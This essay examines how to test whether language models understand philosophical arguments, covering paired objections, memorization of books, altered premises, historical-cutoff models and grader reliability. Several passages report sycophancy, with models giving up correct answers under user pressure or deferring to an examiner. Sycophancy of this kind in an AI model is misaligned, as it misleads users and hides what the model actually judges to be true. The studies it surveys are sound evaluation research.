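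Lee calculates the change in accuracy after a challenge as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers it gives up. With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. If it had started at 90% with the same *c* and *k*, it would have lost about 8 points. Because the same behavior can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, the change in accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model reconsiders or how easily it gives in.

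### Pairing a bad objection with a good one

A better test is to raise two objections to the same answer, one bad and one good, and see whether the model can tell them apart. Suppose a model says that, on Epicurus's premises, a burglary is bad for a sleeping man because he will wake up. The examiner makes two copies of the conversation and raises one objection in each.

In one copy of the conversation, the examiner objects that Epicurus must treat the sleeper and the dead alike, since the sleeper feels nothing while the thief is in the house and the dead feel nothing either. This is a bad objection, because the sleeper will feel the loss in the morning. In the other copy, the examiner objects that a man can wake up and never notice that anything is missing. This is a good objection, because the theft is bad for him only if he feels the loss, and he can wake without feeling it. A model that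 understands the argument should reject the first objection and revise its reason in response to the second.

Let *g* be the share of good objections that a model accepts over many such pairs, and *b* the share of bad ones. Its score is *g* − *b*. A model that accepts every objection scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that accepts none (0 − 0). A model that accepts objections at random also scores about 0, however often it accepts them. Only a model that responds to the difference between good and bad objections can score close to 1.

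Several researchers have built parts of this test. Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of change but used different questions for each, applying pressure where the model had been right and offering evidence where it had been wrong. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) starts from the same right answers for both kinds, then adds pressure from the user, a passage that supports a different answer, or both. A model counts as sycophantic if it adopts the user's unsupported answer and stubborn if it keeps its old answer against the passage. But the passages are deliberately false, so a model could count as stubborn for sticking to the truth. An examiner can avoid this problem by using a good objection instead of a false one.

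Kim and Khashabi's experiment shows why both objections should start from the same answer. They calculated a similar score by subtracting how often models gave up right answers from how often they gave up wrong ones. The score averaged 21 percentage points when the rebuttal included full reasoning, and still averaged 15 when it gave only an answer in the same formal style, with no argument to assess. The models may have recognized the right answer when they saw it, or been less sure of their wrong answers from the start, so most of the score need not have come from judging the reasoning.

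The two objections also need to match in length, tone and confidence, so that the model can't tell them apart by style. Crude fallacies work poorly as the bad objection because a model can recognize them without following the argument. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests models against named types of fallacy, such as personal attacks and circular reasoning, and a model could dismiss a remark about Epicurus's character simply as a personal attack. The objection about the sleeping man is harder to dismiss because it begins with something true and uses Epicurus's own premise.

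The examiner should grade the position a model ends up with, not its tone. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only about 20% of its right answers. Under the sensible rule in *FIGS* (2026), a model may express sympathy but fails if it abandons its position when the user has added nothing relevant to the question. When an objection is good, agreeing with it isn't enough, because the examiner has just pointed out the flaw. The model should also say how it would change its answer. The examiner should credit only what the model adds, a precaution that Challen and Zilles found they needed when grading students (*Scalable Conversational Assessment*, 2026).

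A model that accepts both objections may still understand the argument. To check, the examiner can start a new conversation, attribute the objections to two strangers, and ask which one succeeds. If the model can tell them apart then, but not when the examiner makes them, it was deferring to the examiner and showing less than it understood. If it can't tell them apart either way, it probably doesn't understand that part of the argument.

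Kim and Khashabi's figures show that deference to a user can hide how well a model judges arguments. When the answers appeared side by side, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B were each 26 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. When a user gave the same reasoning in conversation, the gap was still about 26 points for GPT-4.1 but only 11 for Llama-3.3-70B. An examiner who had only argued with the two models would have thought GPT-4.1 much better at judging the arguments.

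One pair of objections, one good and one bad, is not much evidence. A model that accepts objections at random with probability *p* will pass, by accepting the good one and rejecting the bad one, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a quarter. Suppose models that understand the argument pass 80% of the time (an invented figure). A pass is then at least 3.2 times as likely from a model that understands as from one that responds at random. Three passes on unrelated points would be about 33 times as likely, so an examiner who began with even odds between the two explanations could be 97% confident that the model understands.

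## When the model has already read the book

A test with paired objections works only if the model has to judge the objections for itself. If somebody has already published both with replies, the model may only have to remember which one fails. On most subjects an examiner can avoid this by writing a new question. But people have been arguing about Plato, Aristotle and Epicurus for more than two thousand years, and much of that discussion is very probably in a model's training data. Even if the examiner thinks of a clever question, a teacher may have posted it years ago with an answer.

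A model may remember the text of a famous argument, such as Epicurus's sentence "death is nothing to us". It may also remember the standard interpretation, for instance that Epicurus meant being dead and not the process of dying. And it may remember the standard objections. Introductory courses still teach the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1970 reply that death is bad because it deprives people of good things they would otherwise have had.

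Memorizing the text undermines the test least, since an examiner can let the model consult the book anyway. Memorized interpretations and objections are a bigger problem because examiners ask for these in follow-up questions. Suppose a model says that only what people feel can be bad for them, and the examiner asks about a man who never learns that his friends despise him behind his back. Nagel discussed nearly the same case, so the model could answer this seemingly searching question from memory.

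### How much of a book a model can recite

Most measurements concern the text, because wording is easy to check. In an early one, *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang and colleagues investigated which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if a model given the words before it had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it exactly.

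Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorized about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection, but nearly all of Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, no model had memorized as much as 0.4%.

Some commercial models can also recite most of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

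A model may have memorized less of an ancient philosophical work than of a popular novel. English readers use many translations of the *Republic*, so no single wording appears as often as Orwell's. Models are more likely to have memorized the famous lines, because other writers quote them. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi-4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

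An examiner can't rely on a new translation to disguise a book. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on excerpts from 20 books, newly translated into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian. The model still named the author and title 69% of the time. It could fill in a missing name only 6% of the time, so it often recognized a book without remembering its details. Recognition is the bigger problem for an examiner, because a model that has identified the *Republic* can use whatever it has learned from commentaries.

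It is much harder to measure how many interpretations and objections a model has stored. A model can word the same objection in many ways, so researchers have no exact string to search for.

### Plato's square

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates examines an uneducated boy and worries about what the boy has already learned. He asks the boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which would make the area four times as large. Under questioning, he comes to see that the side of the new square should be the diagonal of the old one. Socrates then asks Meno whether anyone has taught the boy geometry. Meno, in whose house the boy grew up, says nobody has.

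Nobody could give that assurance about ChatGPT. In 2025 two education researchers, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, published a study in which they gave it the same problem. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* reports that they expected it to recite Socrates's solution. Instead it used algebra, and kept doing so when they complained that its answer was only approximate. It gave the diagonal solution after they said they were disappointed that it couldn't give an "elegant and exact" answer. When they asked about Plato's dialogue directly, it described the solution correctly.

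They then asked it to double the area of a rectangle without changing its proportions. ChatGPT correctly said that the rectangle's diagonal would not work, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. Socrates's method works because a square's diagonal is √2 times as long as its side, and both sides of the rectangle also need to grow by a factor of √2. Somebody who understood this could have drawn a square on each side of the rectangle and used the diagonals of those squares as the new sides. On a triangle, ChatGPT again began with algebra but reached a correct geometrical answer after some prompting.

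Stylianides took the algebra as a sign that ChatGPT was not just recalling Plato, and Marco thought there was a "vanishingly small" chance that the false claim about the rectangle came from its training data. The rectangle claim is better evidence than the algebra, because textbooks are full of algebra problems about areas, and ChatGPT may have reproduced a more common method than Plato's when it multiplied the side by √2. The mistake about the rectangle looks improvised, but it also suggests that ChatGPT had not understood why the diagonal was useful.

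This was one conversation with a model that is now well out of date. The rectangle problem has also lost most of its value as a test, because the university's article and later news stories describe the trap and ChatGPT's mistake.

### Newly published books

The simplest remedy is to test the model on a book published after its training data ends. Cooper and colleagues checked their own method this way, using Llama models whose training data ended in 2024 and four books from 2025. In one of the books, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only memorized text they found was the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

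NoCha, the test in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), measures comprehension using novels from 2023 and 2024. Each novel comes with pairs of claims about it, one true and one false. A model that has never seen the novel's text or any review of it has to judge the claims from the book.

The novels are long (*Curse of the Soul Collector*, for example, has about 85,000 tokens and *Fourth Wing* about 243,000), so a model may fail because it loses track of details across hundreds of pages, even if it would have understood them in a short story. New books also become familiar to later models. *Fourth Wing* became a bestseller that readers discuss widely online, and a model trained in 2026 has probably seen a good deal of that discussion.

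A further difficulty is that a new book may contain old arguments. A philosopher who publishes a book on death in 2027 will almost certainly discuss Epicurus and Nagel. A model could answer most questions about the book from older commentary, even if every sentence in it is new. An examiner would have to find the few steps that are original to the author and ask about those.

### Invented texts

An examiner can also write a new text, as Challen and Zilles did when they gave students an invented topic in their chat examination. Suppose an imaginary moralist argues that people owe a debt only to someone who can ask for it back, and that a lender who has forgotten the loan can't ask, so nobody owes anything to a forgetful lender. The examiner can then ask how the argument applies to a lender who will find the receipt tomorrow.

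This argument resembles Epicurus's, and the receipt corresponds to the sleeper's waking up. A model might answer well by using the resemblance. That would be fine, since Hills's test of a similar case is meant to measure the ability to carry a distinction from one argument to another.

Software can produce invented problems in bulk. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated random logical formulas and asked which of four sets of values made each one true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98% of the time on small formulas but 35% to 43% of the time on much larger ones. The large formulas required many more steps but no new ideas, so the errors are stronger evidence of slips and shortcuts than of a failure to understand logic.

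Unfamiliar wording can also lower a model's score. o1 correctly picked out the negation of a large formula 75% of the time when the formula used single letters, and 62% when it used random strings of 20 characters. Old-fashioned prose can have the same effect. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had Claude rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes in the prose of the 1800s. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The rewriting can't simply have made the questions harder, because two models trained only on old books did better on the rewritten versions. An examiner who invents an ancient treatise should therefore write it in plain modern English.

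The main drawback of an invented text is that it replaces the book the examiner cares about. An argument someone makes up in an afternoon is likely to be simpler than one of Aristotle's, so a model that handles it well may still misread the *Metaphysics*. The examiner also has no other readers to consult about what the text means, and may have left in an ambiguity that only the model notices.

### Changing one premise

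An examiner can change one premise of a famous argument so that the memorized answer is wrong. For example, Epicurus's first premise could become "Nothing is good or bad for a person except what that person, or somebody who loves them, feels." The dead still feel nothing, but it no longer follows that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because a dead man's friends may grieve for him. An examinee who recites the usual account will say that it does follow.

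Altering the argument can make contamination useful to the examiner. In the invented figures for the sleeper question, essays in the training data cut the likelihood ratio of a right answer from 4 to about 1.1. When the argument is altered, such commentary misleads examinees. If 80% of those who understand the argument still answer correctly but only 10% of the others do, the ratio is 8. Some of the others may still guess right, so the examiner should also ask for a reason.

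*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early use of this method. It tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar kinds of task under unfamiliar rules. In base nine, for instance, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of the 62 it would be in base ten. The models mostly did better than chance but much worse than under the usual rules. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11.

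Their findings on logic bear more directly on philosophy. The models judged more accurately whether a conclusion followed when they otherwise treated the premises as true. They also did better when the conclusion followed and they treated it as true, or when it did not follow and they treated it as false. The models that did best under the usual rules also tended to do best under the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues thought that models could reason as well as recite.

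Later studies found models reciting familiar solutions to puzzles that had been changed so that those solutions no longer worked. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often because they repeated the stock solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests for the same habit in Chinese problems at elementary-school level. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors. Switching was wrong in the altered version, but several models still recommended it.

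The clearest evidence that memorization itself causes models to make mistakes comes from riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles like this, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while a hundred people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorized, but less likely to solve its altered version.

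The models answered without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. The question "How is that possible?" also encourages a clever answer, so a model that looks for a trick is responding to the wording as well as to its memory. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time across both versions, so the format did not prevent every model from doing well.

When a model fails on an altered text, the examiner needs to know whether it couldn't follow the new argument or whether its memory of the old one interfered. Malek and colleagues found a good way to tell, starting with 97 well-known puzzles that they made easy with small edits. In one, chameleons of three colors live on an island, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The original puzzle starts with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of each color, and they can never all become the same color. The edited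 version starts with 15, 15 and 17, so they can, because the two groups of 15 can pair off and all turn the third color. Malek and colleagues then changed the setting of 64 of the easy versions, replacing the chameleons in this one with football fans who change teams.

The table gives the percentage that five of the models got right on those 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Made easy | Made easy, with a new setting |
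|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did better on the easy puzzles when the puzzles no longer looked like the famous ones. The final answer didn't always reveal faulty reasoning. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but only because the usual proof of impossibility no longer applied. It never worked out that the equal groups could pair off. An examiner might have discovered this by asking how the chameleons would do it.

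An examiner can disguise the altered Epicurus in the same way. In the disguised version, nothing makes a shopkeeper richer or poorer except what the shopkeeper or a business partner earns or loses. A retired shopkeeper earns and loses nothing, so being retired can't make a shopkeeper poorer. If a model notices that the partner might lose money but misses the grieving friends in the Epicurus version, it can follow the reasoning, and its memory of Epicurus probably interfered. If it misses both, it more likely has trouble with the reasoning.

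Wu and colleagues also checked separately that each model had understood the new rule, for instance by asking which number follows a given one in base nine. A model may treat an altered premise as a misprint and silently correct it, so the examiner should say that the change is deliberate and ask the model to state the new premise before going on.

This remedy may become less revealing as models improve. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored almost perfectly on varied versions of psychological tests about what other people believe. But the variations on the most famous test kept its general structure, so familiarity may still have helped. An examiner should make a change that reverses the correct answer rather than only changing the names.

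### Models that stop at a given year

Developers can also exclude the commentary by training only on text from before a given date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on English text from before 1931. Its training data very probably includes Plato and much Victorian commentary on him, but should not include Nagel. An examiner could give the model Epicurus's argument, ask for the best objection, and be fairly sure that it had not simply recalled any answer resembling Nagel's from his work.

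Telling a modern model to answer as if the year were 1930 isn't a good substitute for using a historical model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a historical model for classical Chinese, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither instructions nor further training removes a modern model's anachronisms.

Later material still gets into historical models, because old books may carry modern introductions and library records may give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give some details of the Second World War and that an earlier version could name the American president of 1936. To make talkie better at conversation, they also trained it on feedback from Claude and on conversations with Claude, which may have passed on modern ways of arguing.

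Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. They trained it to follow instructions using answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents. The conversational versions of TypewriterLM and talkie showed knowledge of less than 1% of the historical events tested from after the cutoff. This is only partly reassuring, because they also showed little knowledge of earlier events, and a model that retains little of its training data will show little knowledge of any later material in it. TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct further information for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie for 34.5%.

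Their general weakness is a more serious limitation. On a set of hard school science questions, mostly with four options, TypewriterLM scored 28% and talkie 36%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 52%. Levine and colleagues also gave historical models examples of Python, a programming language that didn't exist until decades after their cutoff, and asked for new programs. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a program for encoding messages, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. It may have, but a one-character change is weak evidence.

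A model trained only on old text could fail an examination on Nagel because it isn't good enough at answering questions. Levine and colleagues hope to collect over a trillion tokens of such text, which they estimate would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even if that model did well, its answers would only show what it understood, and the examiner may want to know what Claude or Gemini understands.

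Historical models might be more useful for estimating how much familiarity with a book helps a model. Ranke-4B comes in versions with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). An examiner could give the earliest and latest versions the text of a philosophy book from the 1920s and question both about it. Only the latest version could have been trained on the book and its reviews. If it did much better than the earliest on that book but no better on an invented one, most of the difference would probably come from its training data.

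### Scholars have read the commentaries too

Nobody would take these precautions when examining a professor of Greek philosophy, who has read the same commentaries and can probably quote them. Most people come to understand Epicurus partly by reading what others have said about him, so it would be unfair to mark a model down for doing the same. Knowing the commentaries is a problem only if the reader can't depart from the standard account when the text does.

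People sometimes fail at this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle twenty times might also say that the horse was called Friday. Fascendini and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that people would do better than models if they knew the riddles equally well, because most of their participants apparently didn't know them, and the researchers left out the eight answers from people who did.

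An examiner can therefore let a model use what it remembers and ask whether it still applies. Lucretius defended Epicurus by arguing that nobody minds not having existed before birth, and that the time after death is no different. A model may raise this point unprompted. But suppose the examiner adds the premise that what a person's loved ones feel can also be good or bad for that person. The two periods then differ, because friends grieve for a person after death but nobody missed them before birth. A model that understands the altered argument will recognize that Lucretius's comparison no longer supports Epicurus. The best answer would also mention that Epicurus never held the new premise, but still reason from it.

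## Can a conversation about a text be graded reliably?

Suppose a model says that Lucretius's comparison fails once other people's feelings count, but never mentions the grieving friends. One grader might give full marks because the conclusion is right, and another might give half because the model left out the reason. The writers of a fixed test settle such questions in the answer key before anyone takes it, but an examiner in a conversation often has to decide afterward how to mark an answer that nobody predicted. If the mark depends mostly on the grader, it is poor evidence about the model.

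### How much human graders disagree

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had 200 high-school teachers grade the same two English papers. Marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points, as Brimi (2011) recounts in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*. Twenty-two teachers failed one of the papers, which the student's own teacher had passed. Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics and found less, according to a review by Meadows and Billington. They suspected that only some teachers took marks off for a messy paper.

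Brimi repeated the experiment in 2008 with teachers from one American school district, all trained in the same grading scheme. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave the same student essay scores ranging from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that the teachers' own views may have affected their marks. Similarly, a grader who finds Epicurus repellent might let that lower the score of a model that explains him well.

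Graders are also inconsistent with themselves. Challen and Zilles cite work by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded programming assignments with a shared rubric, a written guide to what earns which mark. The graders' agreement with one another was close to zero, and individuals gave different marks when they regraded the same work.

Medicine has good figures for live examinations. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied 10,145 candidates in a British clinical examination for physicians. Each candidate visited five stations, with two examiners at each who watched the same performance and marked it without conferring. If one of the pair regularly gave lower marks, the difference had to come from the examiner. Examiners also changed partners, so the researchers could compare two people who had never worked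 together through someone who had worked with both. They used this model:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *C* − *T* − *M* − *E*

Here *P* is the probability that a candidate gets a given mark, *C* is the candidate's ability, *T* is the difficulty of the task, *M* is how hard that mark is to earn, and *E* is the examiner's severity. Of the variation attributed in the model to candidates, tasks and examiners, 87% came from the candidates and 12% from the examiners. Correcting for severity would have changed about one result in 25, turning 2.6% of the candidates from failures into passes and 1.5% from passes into failures.

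*Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out that the effect was that small partly because ten examiners saw each candidate. It can be much larger, as in a test of medical students' communication skills described in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, where examiners' severity explained 44% of the variation in scores and the students' ability only 10.3%.

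An examiner's severity does less harm if every candidate faces the same examiners. If Buchanan and Barr examined the whole Chicago class together in 1931, a harsh examiner would have lowered everybody's mark without changing the ranking. This is easy to arrange when comparing language models, since the examiners can test a model whenever they are free. Severity would still affect whether a model passed, and an examiner could be harsher on one kind of answer than another.

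### When the examiner is wrong

Graders can also agree because they share a mistake. According to McElroy, when Adler taught Hume he would ask what Hume said about something, point out that Hume said something else on another page, and ask, "How do you reconcile the two?" The proper answer was "I can't," and graders who all expected a reconciliation could agree in marking it wrong.

One year Richard McKeon, who was visiting the university, came to watch. After about half an hour he interrupted and reconciled the quotations. Adler was furious and told him afterward, "You know Hume can't be defended!" McElroy was in Arizona at the time and later heard the story from Norman Maclean, who had brought McKeon to the class.

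McElroy doesn't say which passages Adler used, but two familiar ones from Hume show how the grading could go wrong. Hume writes that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, and he also argues that no reasoning can justify our expectation that the future will resemble the past. A good student asked to reconcile them might reply that, for Hume, people can't help forming expectations from experience, and that some expectations have much more experience behind them than others. Adler would have marked that answer wrong, while accepting "I can't" from someone who had never opened the book. Under that answer key, a student who doesn't understand the text is more likely to be marked correct than one who does, so a correct answer has a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence of understanding.

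Adler's question was also leading, because it told the students that the passages conflicted, which they should have had to work out themselves. He could have asked what each passage claims and then whether Hume could consistently hold both. An examiner can also find a critic like McKeon before the examination by asking someone who admires the author to attack the answer key.

### Scoring arguments when nobody agrees on the answer

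Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about most of the questions in the great books, so a grader can't just check whether a model reached the right conclusion. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose grading the arguments instead in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it breaks down when the amount of happiness is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant if a utilitarian has made claims only about a finite world.

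The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters, mainly Cooper, scored each one from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much it would damage the text if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique succeeds against those claims, correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a careful reader can work out its meaning. Raters also judged whether the critique contained padding and whether it kept to one issue, then gave an overall score.

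Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the fraction by which a reader who fully believed the text should lower that belief, so a product of 0.25 means lowering it by a quarter. Suppose a text argues that *Z* is true if either *X* or *Y* is, and that *X* and *Y* each have an independent 50% chance of being true. *Z* then has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes *X* lowers this to 50%, a drop of one third. The critique therefore has a strength of 1 and a centrality of about 0.33.

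One text in the dataset concerns another claim associated with Hume, that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises about what is. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The text says that both premises are purely descriptive, because one reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other that her beliefs are true. One critique argues that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another argues that the hidden "ought" is in premise 2, because the argument works only if people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters scored both critiques, and the researchers also report how Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored the first.

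| Score | "Premise 1 contains an 'ought'": raters | "Premise 1 contains an 'ought'": Claude Opus 4 | "Premise 2 is an 'ought' claim": raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The raters are right about premise 1. Someone who reports that Aunt Dahlia believes the moon is made of cheese isn't claiming that it is. Similarly, someone can accept that she thinks Bertie ought to marry without agreeing with her. Claude Opus 4 noted that the premise describes a belief, but then said it "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. This is a standard complaint about such arguments, and the premise does contain the word "ought". The model seems to have recognized the form of a good objection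 without checking that it applied here.

The raters' verdict on premise 2 is easier to dispute. A defender of the argument could say that "everything she believes is true" describes Aunt Dahlia's record, just as "everything she guessed was right" would. A philosopher who accepted this would give the critique a lower score for strength. The three raters are colleagues, so their near-perfect agreement may reflect a shared assumption.

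### How well the raters and models agreed

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means that they are identical. Half of the measure comes from the overall score and the other half from the separate scales. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings on average, while GPT-5's were 0.208 away. Two other colleagues were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. GPT-5 came closest of the models tested, and letting models reason at length before scoring made little difference. (OpenAI has since released several stronger models.)

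In a separate trial, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, individual raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the group's final average. Afterward they were between 0.058 and 0.069 from it. GPT-5 was 0.169 from the same average. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is the study's best evidence that people can grade an argument without first settling the question it is about.

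Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this objection into account. If it largely had, the critique added little. Raters can't settle that question from a written text, but in an oral examination the examiner can ask the examinee.

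Most of the large initial disagreements were about what a text or critique meant, or how much detail a critique needed. Graders of a conversation could settle some of these in advance by agreeing on what the passage means and how fully the examinee must explain a point. Disagreements about middling answers will probably be harder to resolve. Cooper and colleagues found that differences between scores near 0 or 1 usually had a reason they could discuss, while differences between scores in the middle sometimes had none. A few broad grades may therefore reflect graders' judgments more accurately than a score out of 100.

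### Letting a computer check the logic

Part of the grading needs no human judgment. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns an ordinary argument into a numbered list of premises, including unstated ones, and a conclusion. A language model first looks for fallacies, then writes a reconstruction and translates it into logical formulas. A logic solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any premise the conclusion doesn't need.

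A model next translates the formulas back into English, and a model judge compares the result with the original text. It checks that the premises are accurate, that none is missing and that none is superfluous. For example, if the author wrote that a certain medicine reduces cold symptoms, a reconstruction in which all medicines do so is inaccurate. When a reconstruction fails a check, the model gets feedback and tries again. An argument with a formal fallacy skips the solver, since a faithful reconstruction of it should be invalid.

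Because the system keeps revising, all of its reconstructions passed the validity test. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, produced valid ones 81% of the time. A human expert checked the steps that depend on a language model. The expert found that 99.0% of 209 translations into logic were correct, and that the judge was right in 89.2% of 120 verdicts on which of two reconstructions was more faithful. The judge therefore erred about one time in nine on faithfulness to the author's argument, which matters most to an examiner.

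It is also easy to make an argument valid without explaining why its conclusion follows. Suppose an examiner gives a model only two of Epicurus's claims, that the dead feel nothing and that being dead is therefore not bad for them. The examiner then asks for the missing premise. One model might answer that nothing is good or bad for a person except what that person feels. Another might answer that if the dead feel nothing, being dead is not bad for them. The solver would accept both, but the second answer only restates the step from premise to conclusion, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a burglary is bad for a sleeping man. Ryu and colleagues deliberately add a premise of this kind when an argument's premises were never meant to guarantee its conclusion.

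Hutchins's students couldn't pick out the premises and conclusions in Lucretius until he wrote the argument on the board. A system like this could help an examiner test that skill in a language model by checking whether the premises the model finds are enough for the conclusion, but a person would still have to compare those premises with the text. One argument can have several faithful reconstructions, as Ryu and colleagues acknowledge, so the examiner shouldn't penalize a model just because its version differs from the answer key.

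### Ideas that came from the examiner

If an examiner asks whether it matters that the burgled man will wake up, the examinee only has to say yes. A grader who reads the answer without the question may credit the examinee with the examiner's idea. Challen and Zilles designed their typed examination to prevent this. One language model, the interviewer, talks to the student. Another, the evaluator, has the rubric and the reference answers. After each reply, the evaluator tells the interviewer what to do next, such as ask for more detail or move on. The interviewer has no access to the answers, so in principle it can't give them away.

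The rubric also lowers the mark when the interviewer has to draw an idea out. For example, students explaining the Turing test get full credit for volunteering that an interrogator, a person and a machine communicate only by text. They can still get full credit after a general prompt about how the test is set up. They get partial credit if the interviewer has to ask who takes part, and none if they add nothing to what the interviewer said.

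Challen and Zilles first tried the system on simulated students, which were language models playing parts such as a weak student, a confident fabricator and someone who tries to extract the answers. Playing ignorant is hard for a language model, which might reveal something about the Turing test from its training even when playing a student who knows nothing about it. The researchers therefore invented the "Korvath Procedure", a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, and told each simulated student only what that student should know. After some revision, all 11 simulated students received the intended grades.

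Challen and Zilles then used the system in an AI literacy course with 11 students, who made 41 attempts that didn't count toward their course grades. Of the 40 attempts that received a grade, half got the highest of the four possible grades. After the semester, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 regrade the transcripts without seeing the original grades. Its grades matched the originals only 35% of the time, and it gave the top grade to two of the 40 attempts.

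The difference in grades came mainly from the grading method rather than the model. GPT-5.2 had originally graded turn by turn during the conversation, and gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed questions. When it graded the complete transcripts instead, it agreed with Claude Fable 5 on 65% of them and was within one grade on all but one.

To reproduce the fault, the researchers added a simulated student who knows everything but volunteers nothing. This student should have earned at most the second-highest grade, but the original system gave it the highest. The evaluator had put terms from the reference answers into its guidance, so the interviewer revealed them. The same student received the third-highest grade in a later reading of the whole transcript.

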